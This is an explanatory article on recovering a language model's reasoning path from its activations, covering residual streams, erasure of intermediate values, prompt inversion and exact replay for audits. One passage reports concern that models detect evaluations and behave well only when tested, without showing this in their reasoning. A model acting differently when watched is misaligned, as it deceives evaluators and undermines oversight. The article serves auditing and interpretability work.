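# Can auditors reconstruct how an AI model reached a conclusion from its activations?

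## What does the auditor want to recover, and what is left to inspect?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts how it continues. To predict the next word, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and any reasoning it does without writing something down takes place in them. An auditor here is anyone who has to establish afterwards how a model reached an answer, such as an outside evaluator or an engineer at the developer investigating a failure. Sometimes the answer itself is enough, but often it is not, because a right answer can come from a bad method, and a method that worked once may fail on the next case. How much of the method an auditor can recover from the activations depends partly on how the network computes and partly on what anyone saved.

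### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text as tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run through all the model's layers is called a forward pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes.

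In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) picture a pass as a row of columns, one for each token position. At the bottom of its column, each token becomes a vector called an embedding, which had 512 numbers in the original transformer and has many more in large models today. The vector then goes up through 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward step (often called an "MLP"), which transforms the vector at each position separately. At the top of the last column, an output layer turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

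The textbook illustrates attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." If the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road instead of the chicken. A model that works from left to right processes "it" before the last word, so the vector at "it" has to draw on both "chicken" and "road". To do this, the model computes three more vectors at every position, called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at each position up to and including "it", and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key to keep the scores in range. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer has many units that do this in parallel, called attention heads, and each has its own way of computing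 queries, keys and values, fixed in training.

No layer replaces the vector it receives; it adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and describe it as the channel through which all layers communicate. After two layers it holds

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are what the attention steps added, and m₁ and m₂ are what the feedforward steps added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the same sum for any number of layers. (The formula omits a rescaling of the vector, known as layer normalisation.)

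A running sum is awkward for an auditor because the next layer receives only the total, without a list of what was added. If the total were a single number, such as 80, the auditor could not tell what went into it. But a vector with thousands of entries can preserve more, because components can write in different directions within it. Elhage and colleagues note that what a component writes then stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. An early result therefore may or may not still be present at the final layer.

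After a forward pass, serving software routinely saves the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache to speed up generation. The model can reuse them for the next token because no position draws on later ones, so recomputing them would give the same results. The cache leaves out queries because attention at a new token uses only that token's own query. *Vegas* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, describes how the model first processes the whole prompt in parallel to fill the cache, then produces tokens one at a time, extending the cache as it goes. The cache is at best a partial record of the run, because it holds keys and values computed from the residual stream at each layer but not the stream itself.

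### Reasoning inside a pass and reasoning on the page

A forward pass has a fixed depth. Information moves up the layers and, through attention, from earlier positions to later ones. Nothing moves from a high layer back down to a low one. If a model with 60 layers arrives at some result in layer 50 and the next step of the work needs layer 5, the result can get there only as a token, which enters at the bottom of the next column. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, build their case for monitoring written reasoning on this fact: in a standard transformer, any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the text at some point. The text that a model writes out before its answer is its chain of thought. (Some newer designs pass vectors from step to step instead, and the rule does not bind them.)

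"The model's reasoning" can refer to the steps it writes out in tokens, which last as long as someone keeps the transcript, or to the computation in the activations of each forward pass, including the passes that produced those tokens. If a model writes "74 + 6 = 80", the text doesn't show how it got the 74. According to Korbak and colleagues, a chain of thought represents only part of the reasoning, and so do the activations at any one layer.

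### Two questions with the same answer

Suppose one person asks a model for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and another asks for the atomic number of mercury. Both answers are 80. If the model must answer immediately, without writing out any steps, and its vocabulary contains "80" as a single token, the two outputs will be identical. The computations that produce them should still differ, because the sum requires recalling two facts and adding them, while the mercury question requires recalling only one fact.

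The set-up is realistic because recent models can handle questions of this form without a chain of thought. Greenblatt tests this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, including with questions that add atomic numbers to other facts.

The model could reach 80 in more than one way. In the way a person would expect, early layers produce 74 at the position of "tungsten" and 6 at the position of "carbon", attention carries both to the last position, and a later feedforward step produces 80 there. The 74 and the 6 are intermediate values, which the model computes on the way to its answer but doesn't output. The model might instead have seen this exact sum in training and recalled the total, or it might have made a rough estimate that happened to be right.

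This can mislead the auditor, because anyone who has read the question can write down "74, 6, 80" without examining the model, and the list will look like a finding. An account of the path is useful only if it depends on the run, so that it would have been different if the model had recalled the total from memory.

### What "path" can mean

People who ask for the path may be after different things, and evidence that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

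The simplest goal is to recover the intermediate values in the order of the layers where they appear, first 74 and 6, then 80. The model processes all positions of the prompt in parallel, so 74 and 6 may well appear in the same layer.

An engineer who wants to repair a fault needs to know which components carried those values, such as which attention head brought the 74 to the last position and which feedforward step did the addition. Researchers call such a description a circuit. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, whose nodes are components or the features they represent and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Different circuits can produce the same list of values. For example, the model might produce the 74 at the word "tungsten" and then move it to the last position, or it might first move the information that the element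 is tungsten to the last position and convert it to 74 there.

An auditor may also want to recover the considerations that would have changed the answer. If the auditor replaces carbon with nitrogen, element 7, a model that really adds should produce 81. These considerations matter most in an audit of loan decisions, where the applicant wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed the decision and does not care which attention heads carried the postcode. An auditor can test some considerations from outside the model by editing the input and watching the output, which Barez and colleagues class as behavioural rather than mechanistic interpretability.

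Other considerations aren't stated in the input, so the auditor can't edit them there. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, is concerned about "evaluation awareness", in which a model detects that it is being tested, sometimes with no sign of this in its chain of thought. The model's conclusion that it is being tested is an intermediate value, like the 74. An auditor can try to change it by rewriting the prompt, but that changes other things too. To change only that conclusion, the auditor has to intervene in the model's computation during the run.

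A full reasoning path consists of the intermediate values, their order and the effect each had on the answer. It does not include the model's components, though tracing them may be the best way to find the path.

### What the auditor may hold

Much depends on the material available. The table sets out six cases, with the tungsten question as the example.

| What the auditor holds | In the tungsten example | What is missing |
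|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | The token "80" | Any sign of the route; the mercury question yields the same token |
| One final activation | The vector at the last position after the last layer, from which the output layer derives "80" | All earlier layers and all other positions |
| All positions at one layer | One vector for each token of the question, say after layer 20 | What the layers before and after did |
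| The full trace | Every activation at every layer and position | What the vectors mean, and what the model would have done otherwise |
| The weights and the input | The model itself and the exact question | The activations, until someone runs the model again |
| A written log | Any steps the model wrote out, such as "74 + 6 = 80", and any tool calls | Whatever the model computed without writing it |

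The cases can't be ranked from least to most informative. A full trace without the weights records one run in complete detail, but the auditor can't use it to find out what would have happened if the 74 had been a 73. With the weights and the input but no recorded activations, the auditor can regenerate the activations through a replay, which means running the same model on the same input. With the weights and the activations of all positions at one layer, the auditor can compute every later layer for those positions, because the later layers depend on nothing else. This computation doesn't recover the earlier layers.

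Outside evaluators seldom get to choose among these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three grades. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as certain activations or token probabilities, and white-box access covers the whole model, including the ability to retrain it. The paper finds that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. In the terms of the table, such an evaluator has the answer and sometimes a written log. Apollo Research argues that this is too little when a model may behave well only because it has detected the test. Apollo would gain from wider access, but any evaluator who sees only text does face this difficulty.

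White-box access lets an evaluator read a model's activations during new runs. But investigating a past run requires the activations from that run, and these are normally gone. Serving software reuses the memory that held a vector once the next layer has used it.

Keeping everything would take a lot of storage. *PackKV* (2025), a paper on compressing the KV cache, reports that a version of CodeLlama with seven billion parameters, a fairly small model, needs 50 gigabytes for the cache at a context of 100,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 14 gigabytes. The cache therefore holds about half a megabyte for every token, while the token's text needs only a few bytes. A full trace would be several times larger, because it would also include the queries, the residual stream and the inner values of the feedforward steps. According to Elhage and colleagues, a feedforward step typically has four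 times as many inner values as the residual stream has dimensions.

A developer could save only the last activation of each pass, which takes very little storage, but some information may be lost earlier, while the model is still computing. Elhage and colleagues found hints in 2021 that certain attention heads and feedforward neurons free up room in the residual stream by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative. Where this happens, the 74 may be gone from the stream before the model produces its 80.

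## Do models really overwrite their intermediate results?

Elhage and colleagues had reason to expect models to delete intermediate results, because the residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of components that use it. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the feedforward neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and just as many neurons above read from it. If room is that scarce, a model could benefit from deleting results it no longer needs. The evidence in 2021 was indirect and came from the weights. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one that triggers them, and some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and have weights that flip the sign of what they read. Elhage and colleagues called this "memory management" and added that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

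### Measuring what is left

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) made the conjecture testable in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They define erasure as three steps within a forward pass. First, a component writes its output into the residual stream. Later components then read and use that output. Finally, an erasing component reads the output and writes its negative, so that the two cancel.

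To see how much of an output remains, they use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

Here b is the output that the component wrote, and a is the residual stream at some later point. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a component writes b = (3, 0). Some layers later, the stream holds a = (0.3, 5). The dot product is 0.3 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 0.9 and |b|² is 9, so the ratio is 0.1, meaning a tenth of the original output is left. The 5 doesn't affect the ratio because it lies in a direction perpendicular to b.

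Researchers can use the same formula to help find the component that erased b, by replacing the stream with a component's output. A component that wrote (−2.7, 0) would have a ratio of −0.9. But a component that wrote (−2.7, 4) for some other purpose, without reading b, would have the same ratio and lower the share just as much. To establish erasure, researchers have to show that the component's output depends on b.

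### One head in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, using 300 random samples of its training data. They tracked the output of every attention head and feedforward step through the model. The clearest case of erasure was the output of one head in layer 0, the first layer. It stayed almost intact through layer 1. In layer 2, six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of it.

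The researchers then blocked the erasing heads from reading the early head's output by subtracting it from the input they use to compute their value vectors. The share of the output that survived the attention step in layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the erasure depends on these heads reading the output.

Erasure can mislead anyone who judges a component by its output alone. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, applies the model's output layer to a single component's output to see which tokens that component favours. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this method indicates that the early head favours "bottom" over "top". The result hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so the head was not using the sentence.

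The study covers only one head in one small model, and that head is unusual. If its output favours "bottom" whatever the text, at least part of what the later heads remove is the same in every run, and an auditor would not need that part to explain a particular answer. The 74 in the tungsten question is different because it depends on the input.

### Larger models

Larger models do seem to drop the identity of the words they have read. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined the OPT models, which have from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found neurons that fire only on one word and its variants. One fires on "weather", raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of these neurons lower the score of the token that triggers them. This is useful because the network has to turn the current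 word into a prediction of the next one.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from an activation, to identify the current token and its neighbours in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "northeastern", showed the same drop. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole. However, their probes were linear, so the information may have moved into a form that the probes couldn't detect. They also tested only Llama models, and only names that the models had learned.

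Other researchers compare whole layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream and what the stream already contains. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is negative for much of the first half of the model, which means those layers add vectors that point partly against the stream. It turns positive around the middle, and later layers strengthen what is already there. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar switch in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

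It is less clear where in the network most of the deletion happens. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. They found that neurons that reinforce what they detect dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that reduce it. This is nearly the reverse of the layer-level pattern. The two measurements can both be right, because one concerns the weights of single neurons and the other concerns the combined output of a layer when the model runs. Neither measurement shows where a given value disappears.

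The best evidence from recent models concerns neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of all pairs of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to oppose the one just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart do not oppose each other on average, and the effect is absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. If two contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 is also a projection ratio of −0.2, so the next layer would remove about a fifth of what the previous layer wrote. This is an average over directions, some of which the next layer cancels fully and others of which it reinforces. Interventions showed that the next layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution,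 so the opposition is unlikely to be accidental.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers producing candidate features and the next layers removing the unsuitable ones. If they are right, much of what disappears never contributed to the answer, and an auditor who found a value in one layer would have to check whether the model later used it.

Sometimes later steps cancel a value almost completely. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied "massive activations", extremely large values that appear in a few entries of the stream at a few tokens. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and feedforward steps, step 14 writes these values, and steps 70 and 72 write values of about the same size and the opposite sign. However, massive activations are nearly constant, and Sun and colleagues liken them to fixed parameters of the model, so an auditor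 loses little information when they are cancelled.

A model can also leave a result in place after it has finished using it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort numbers. In the 17 models that relied on both layers, they deleted the first attention step's output from the stream as soon as the next step had read it. On average, 99.9% of predictions stayed the same, so the models had been leaving the output in the stream after it was no longer useful.

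None of these studies followed a computed result, such as the 74, from the layer that produced it to a layer that removed it. Large transformers do erase information, many of them routinely, but an auditor cannot assume either that a particular intermediate value was erased or that it survived.

### Four ways to lose a value

Erasure removes a direction from the stream. A value can also get lost through mixing, when later layers add so much that it no longer stands out. Voita and colleagues describe such information as "buried" and contrast it with information the model removes explicitly. Mixing gets worse with depth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream grows as layers add to it, so each layer's share shrinks.

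*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added a small artificial vector to the stream at different depths and measured how far the resulting change still pointed in the original direction at the top. The score was 0.11 for a vector added just before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for one added before layer 11, depending on the kind of direction. The change can turn away from its original direction without any component targeting the vector, because every later layer responds to the altered stream and adds changes of its own.

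Erasure and mixing are part of the model's computation, so a replay reproduces them exactly. They don't affect activations already saved from an earlier layer.

The software that runs the model discards activations when it reuses their memory. The vector that contains the 74 may still be intact when this happens. Developers discard activations deliberately in training to save memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a set-up that recomputes attention outputs instead of storing them. A replay also recovers discarded activations by recomputing them.

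Eviction from the KV cache is more troublesome. The cache grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers, according to *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on leaving out tokens to save time and memory. If a system drops a token's keys and values partway through an answer, later tokens can no longer attend to them, and the rest of the run may come out differently. A replay with a complete cache would then perform a different computation from the original, so the auditor would have to know which entries the system dropped and when.

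### Why copies survive elsewhere

A component that erases the 74 by subtracting it at the word "tungsten" changes the stream only at that position. By then the 74 may have reached the last position, which the subtraction does not affect.

Attention heads can also read a result before it is erased. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head in layer 3 can read earlier tokens only as they stood at layer 3. If the 74 is present at "tungsten" in layer 20 and a component erases it in layer 25, heads in the layers between can still read it. The keys and values from those layers also stay in the KV cache, although they may not preserve the 74 in a form that anyone can read. Because a head cannot read from a higher layer at another position, the model sometimes has to compute the same information twice, at two positions.

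Feucht and colleagues found an example of this local loss, in which the identity of "Star" fades at the position of "Wars" but not at its own position. The forum post *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* describes an attempt to make a small model forget a fact about a coin by narrowing its residual stream. Narrowing alone did not work, probably because attention could derive the fact again from the context.

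This redundancy has limits. Suppose the question asks for twice the sum of the two atomic numbers, and the model first arrives at 80 at the last position. Attention can't carry information to earlier positions, so none of them can receive a copy. If a later layer erases the 80 while computing 160, the activations after that layer may no longer contain it. Values that first appear in late layers may also have little influence on other positions. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the model at earlier tokens, the processing of later tokens barely changed, except for some layers at the very top.

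### Attention residuals

In an ordinary residual stream, earlier features remain in the sum but are "no longer individually addressable", as Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) write in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*. A newer design, attention residuals, changes this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the running total with a list. Each attention or feedforward step appends its output to the list, and the next step takes as its input a weighted sum of the entries:

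h = α₀s₀ + α₁s₁ + … + αₘsₘ

Here s₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs so far. To set the weights, the model rescales each entry to a standard length, takes its dot product with a vector learned for that step in training, and applies the softmax function. This is attention across layers instead of tokens. Layer 30 can take most of its input from layer 3 and almost nothing from the layers in between.

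When a model keeps a full list of its layers' outputs, no later layer can delete an entry. A later layer can write an output that cancels the 74 when the two are added together, but the original output stays in the list. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this growing memory with hyper-connections, another new design, which adds each output to a fixed number of parallel streams and keeps no separate copy.

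Keeping every output takes memory, so Chen and colleagues also offer a version that groups layers into blocks and keeps only the sum of each block's outputs. In the 80-billion-parameter AliceAI model, one block spans four transformer layers. Erasure and mixing can still occur inside a block, so an auditor who has only the sums faces the same difficulty as before, but across fewer layers. An auditor also cannot assume that a model uses the design just because its developer invented it. Sebastian Raschka notes in an explainer, also titled *Attention Residuals*, that the released 48-billion-parameter version of Kimi Linear still uses ordinary addition.

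*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests a different design, which has two streams. Layers can erase from one but only append to the other, and the output layer reads only the append-only stream. Such a model could still compute the 74 in the erasable stream and then erase it.

A server can discard even a full list of layer outputs once the forward pass ends, because later tokens attend to the keys and values of earlier positions, not to those outputs.

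## Does the final activation still determine how it was produced?

Suppose the server kept only one vector from a run, the activation at the last position after the last layer. Later layers may have erased the 74 or made it hard to find. But if the vector identifies the prompt, it could still be enough to reconstruct the run, because the same model will compute the same values again from the same prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the vector does identify the prompt for almost all parameter settings.

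Write r(s; θ) for the final activation that a transformer with parameters θ computes for the prompt s. According to the theorem, if the developer starts from random parameters and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The question about tungsten and carbon and the question about mercury both lead to the token "80", but the final activations behind the two answers differ.

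This is compatible with erasure, because the theorem guarantees only that the two vectors differ, perhaps by a tiny amount in a direction that means nothing to a reader. It does not guarantee that anyone can read the 74 from the final vector. To recover the 74, the auditor has to work out the prompt, rerun the model on it and look in the layers where the model first computed the value.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

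In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and look for parameters that give both the same final activation, which they call a collision. Suppose a toy model has a single parameter θ, and its output is θ² for one prompt and θ + 2 for the other. The outputs collide only when θ² = θ + 2, so θ must be 2 or −1. If someone draws θ at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of getting exactly 2 or −1 is zero.

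The components of a real transformer are real-analytic functions, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes them exactly. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is anything built from them by adding, multiplying, dividing by something other than zero, or feeding one into another. The squared distance between the two final activations is therefore a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero.

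One parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the layers' contributions, leaving the final vector as the token's embedding plus a code for its position, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and carry that token's identity to the last position.

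That result covers a model with random parameters, but training might still move the parameters to values where two prompts collide. Suppose training minimises (θ − 2)²/2 in the toy model. The gradient is θ − 2, so a step of size 1 would move every θ to exactly 2, where the prompts collide. A step of size 0.5 only halves the distance to 2, so no finite number of such steps reaches 2 unless θ started there. Nikolaou and colleagues assume step sizes between 0 and 1 and show that, outside a set of measure zero, a training step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten it to zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after each step. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

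The proof has exceptions. Two tokens are indistinguishable if a developer gives them the same embedding. As it stands, the proof also covers only models whose computations are real-analytic. This excludes models that use quantization (rounding numbers to a coarse grid) or functions with a kink, such as the ReLU function in some older models. It also excludes mixture-of-experts models, because they send each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, and this choice is abrupt. Finally, the proof assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods such as Adam.

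Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts in six models, or about five billion pairs per model. They counted two activations as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions at any layer. For four of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B, they reported that the closest pair was at least 0.001 apart in the first layer and at least 0.6 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions.

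### From activations back to the prompt

Although only one prompt fits a vector, an auditor still needs a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from left to right, but it needs the activations of all positions at one layer, not just the final vector. This works because the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it.

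Suppose a vocabulary has three words, "tungsten", "plus" and "carbon", and an auditor has the layer 20 activation saved at each position of an unknown three-word prompt. The auditor runs the model on each word alone and compares the result with the first saved activation. Only "tungsten" matches. The auditor then runs "tungsten tungsten", "tungsten plus" and "tungsten carbon", and compares the activation at the second position with the second saved one. This time "tungsten plus" matches. Three more trials show that the third word is "carbon". The search takes at most nine trials, while testing every three-word prompt would take up to 27.

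The saving grows quickly with the length of the prompt. For ten tokens and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Mistral-7B, SIPIT needs at most 320,000 trials, whereas there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. SIPIT also uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every prompt exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. The method tolerates noise, provided the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. With weights rounded to four bits, SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

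*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower variant that makes errors easier to see. At each position, the method uses gradients to adjust an artificial embedding until the model's last-layer activation matches the saved one. It then looks for real tokens near that embedding and tests them. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered 66.9% of prompts with up to 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a set of 100 and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the more accurate version of the slower method.

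The method can check whether its recovery is correct without the original text. It runs each recovered token through the model and adds up the differences between the resulting activations and the saved ones. By the end of a prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude. Most errors involve common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits are easier to recover, which helps an auditor who needs to know which elements the user asked about.

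Both methods need one activation for every position. An auditor with only the final vector can't check the prompt one word at a time and has to search all possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues state that recovery is still possible in principle but leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

Attempts to learn the inverse function have had little success with longer texts. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct web text from the final activation alone. With small Llama and Qwen models, the decoders identified about 35% of the tokens in 16-token passages. In 512-token passages they identified between 5% and 6%, hardly more than the 4.7% a decoder identified with a small untrained transformer. Badger concludes that such activations contain little information about the input. This is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou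 and colleagues, because Badger means information that a decoder can learn to extract with about 24 hours of computation on a high-end GPU. Badger's figures are more relevant than the theorem to an auditor who has one vector and no idea of the prompt.

An auditor who has some idea of the prompt is much better off, because checking a guess takes a single forward pass. If the vector came from one of a thousand customer requests on file, the auditor can run all thousand and see which one reproduces it. But the guess has to include the whole prompt. If the provider's software added a timestamp, none of the requests would reproduce the vector until the auditor also found the right timestamp.

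In most audits, someone will have kept the prompt, so the auditor can skip recovering it from the activations. The results then matter mainly for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text and should have the same data-protection duties.

### What a replay recovers

An auditor who has the prompt and the weights can replay the run and save everything, including the activations from before a component erased the 74. Anything lost during a pass can therefore be recovered, as long as the replay performs the same computation as the original.

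Actual models store numbers with limited precision, so different prompts can produce the same final vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible final vectors, and some prompts must share one. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so two texts that people might actually write are still unlikely to share a vector. This limit doesn't apply when the activations at every position are available, because each additional token adds another vector.

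Coarser rounding of the activations makes the problem worse because it merges values that were close together. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four-bit activations, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports near-collisions at all depths, with a sharp rise in the last third of the layers. At full precision, they occurred only in early layers and only at the loosest tolerance. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to four or eight bits. Rounded weights still define a smooth function, though a slightly different one.

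A model that picks its words partly at random can give a different answer each time, but an auditor who has the sampled tokens can replay the computation without repeating the random choices, because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. For the same reason, the final activation of the last pass identifies all the text up to that point, including what the model wrote. The replay also gives the probability of each token. If the model's answer depended on a word with a probability of 3%, the auditor will see that the choice was unlikely, but no activation explains why the random draw selected it.

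Tool outputs work the same way. If a model looks up tungsten in an online table, the response enters its context as tokens, and the replay needs those tokens, not the table. Calling the tool again would be a mistake, because the table may have changed and some calls, such as sending an email, have effects that shouldn't be repeated. The activations contain no information about what happened inside the tool beyond what its response reveals.

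The theorem covers only prompts within a single model. A model with other weights could produce the same vector from a different prompt, so the auditor has to know which version served the request. If the auditor can't run that version because the developer has retired it or refuses access, they can't replay the computation.

Finally, a replay reproduces the activation values but doesn't explain them. The auditor may have the exact vector that contains the 74 without knowing which direction in the vector represents it, or whether the model used it.

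### Why the same run can come out differently

A replay is guaranteed to be exact only in theory, because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most probable token. Horace He explained the main cause in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A forward pass involves billions of additions, and the GPU software groups them in whatever way is fastest. The fastest grouping depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

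To see how much this matters, He asked the model Qwen3-235B a thousand times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the most probable token. The answers included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After He replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all thousand answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a thousand requests from 26 seconds to 42.

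*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the same sensitivity to the number and type of GPUs. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. An auditor who has such a model generate a new response to the original prompt may therefore get a different argument, and reconstruct how the model reached its conclusion in the new run instead of the original one.

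Saved tokens prevent this because the auditor can supply the original text at every step. A rounding difference can then change the activations slightly, but it can't change the text the model processes next. The auditor can also process the whole text in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating them one by one.

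A small numerical error remains. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) measured differences of 1% to 5% in one model's activations between an older and a newer version of NVIDIA's software. An error of this size probably leaves a value such as the 74 readable, but it may matter when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, as with Feynman's birthplace. It may also matter in mixture-of-experts models. Karvonen and colleagues note that which experts process a token can depend on the other requests in the batch, so the replay could use different parts of the model.

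Cankaya also shows that the error is avoidable. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit in nearly all cases, without special settings, when the GPU type, software versions, weights, batch size and division of work among GPUs were all fixed. Two physical GPUs of the same type also gave identical results. The number of other requests in the batch affected the results, but their content never did. The exception was a routine for some compressed models that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, because nobody can reproduce that order.

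The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B processing a 4,000-token text, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. However, processing the saved text in one pass may produce different rounding than generating it token by token, so a replay that has to match to the last bit must follow the original steps.

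A provider can also make its runs easier to replay from the start:

- *BlockLock* (2026) sets out conditions under which a server produces bit-identical tokens and cache entries regardless of the other requests it handles, as long as its hardware and software stay the same.
- *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends exact agreement to three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, though only for the linear layers, which do the matrix multiplications.
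- *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers made every training step reproducible on ordinary processors as well as NVIDIA and Apple chips, at the cost of matrix multiplications that run several times slower.

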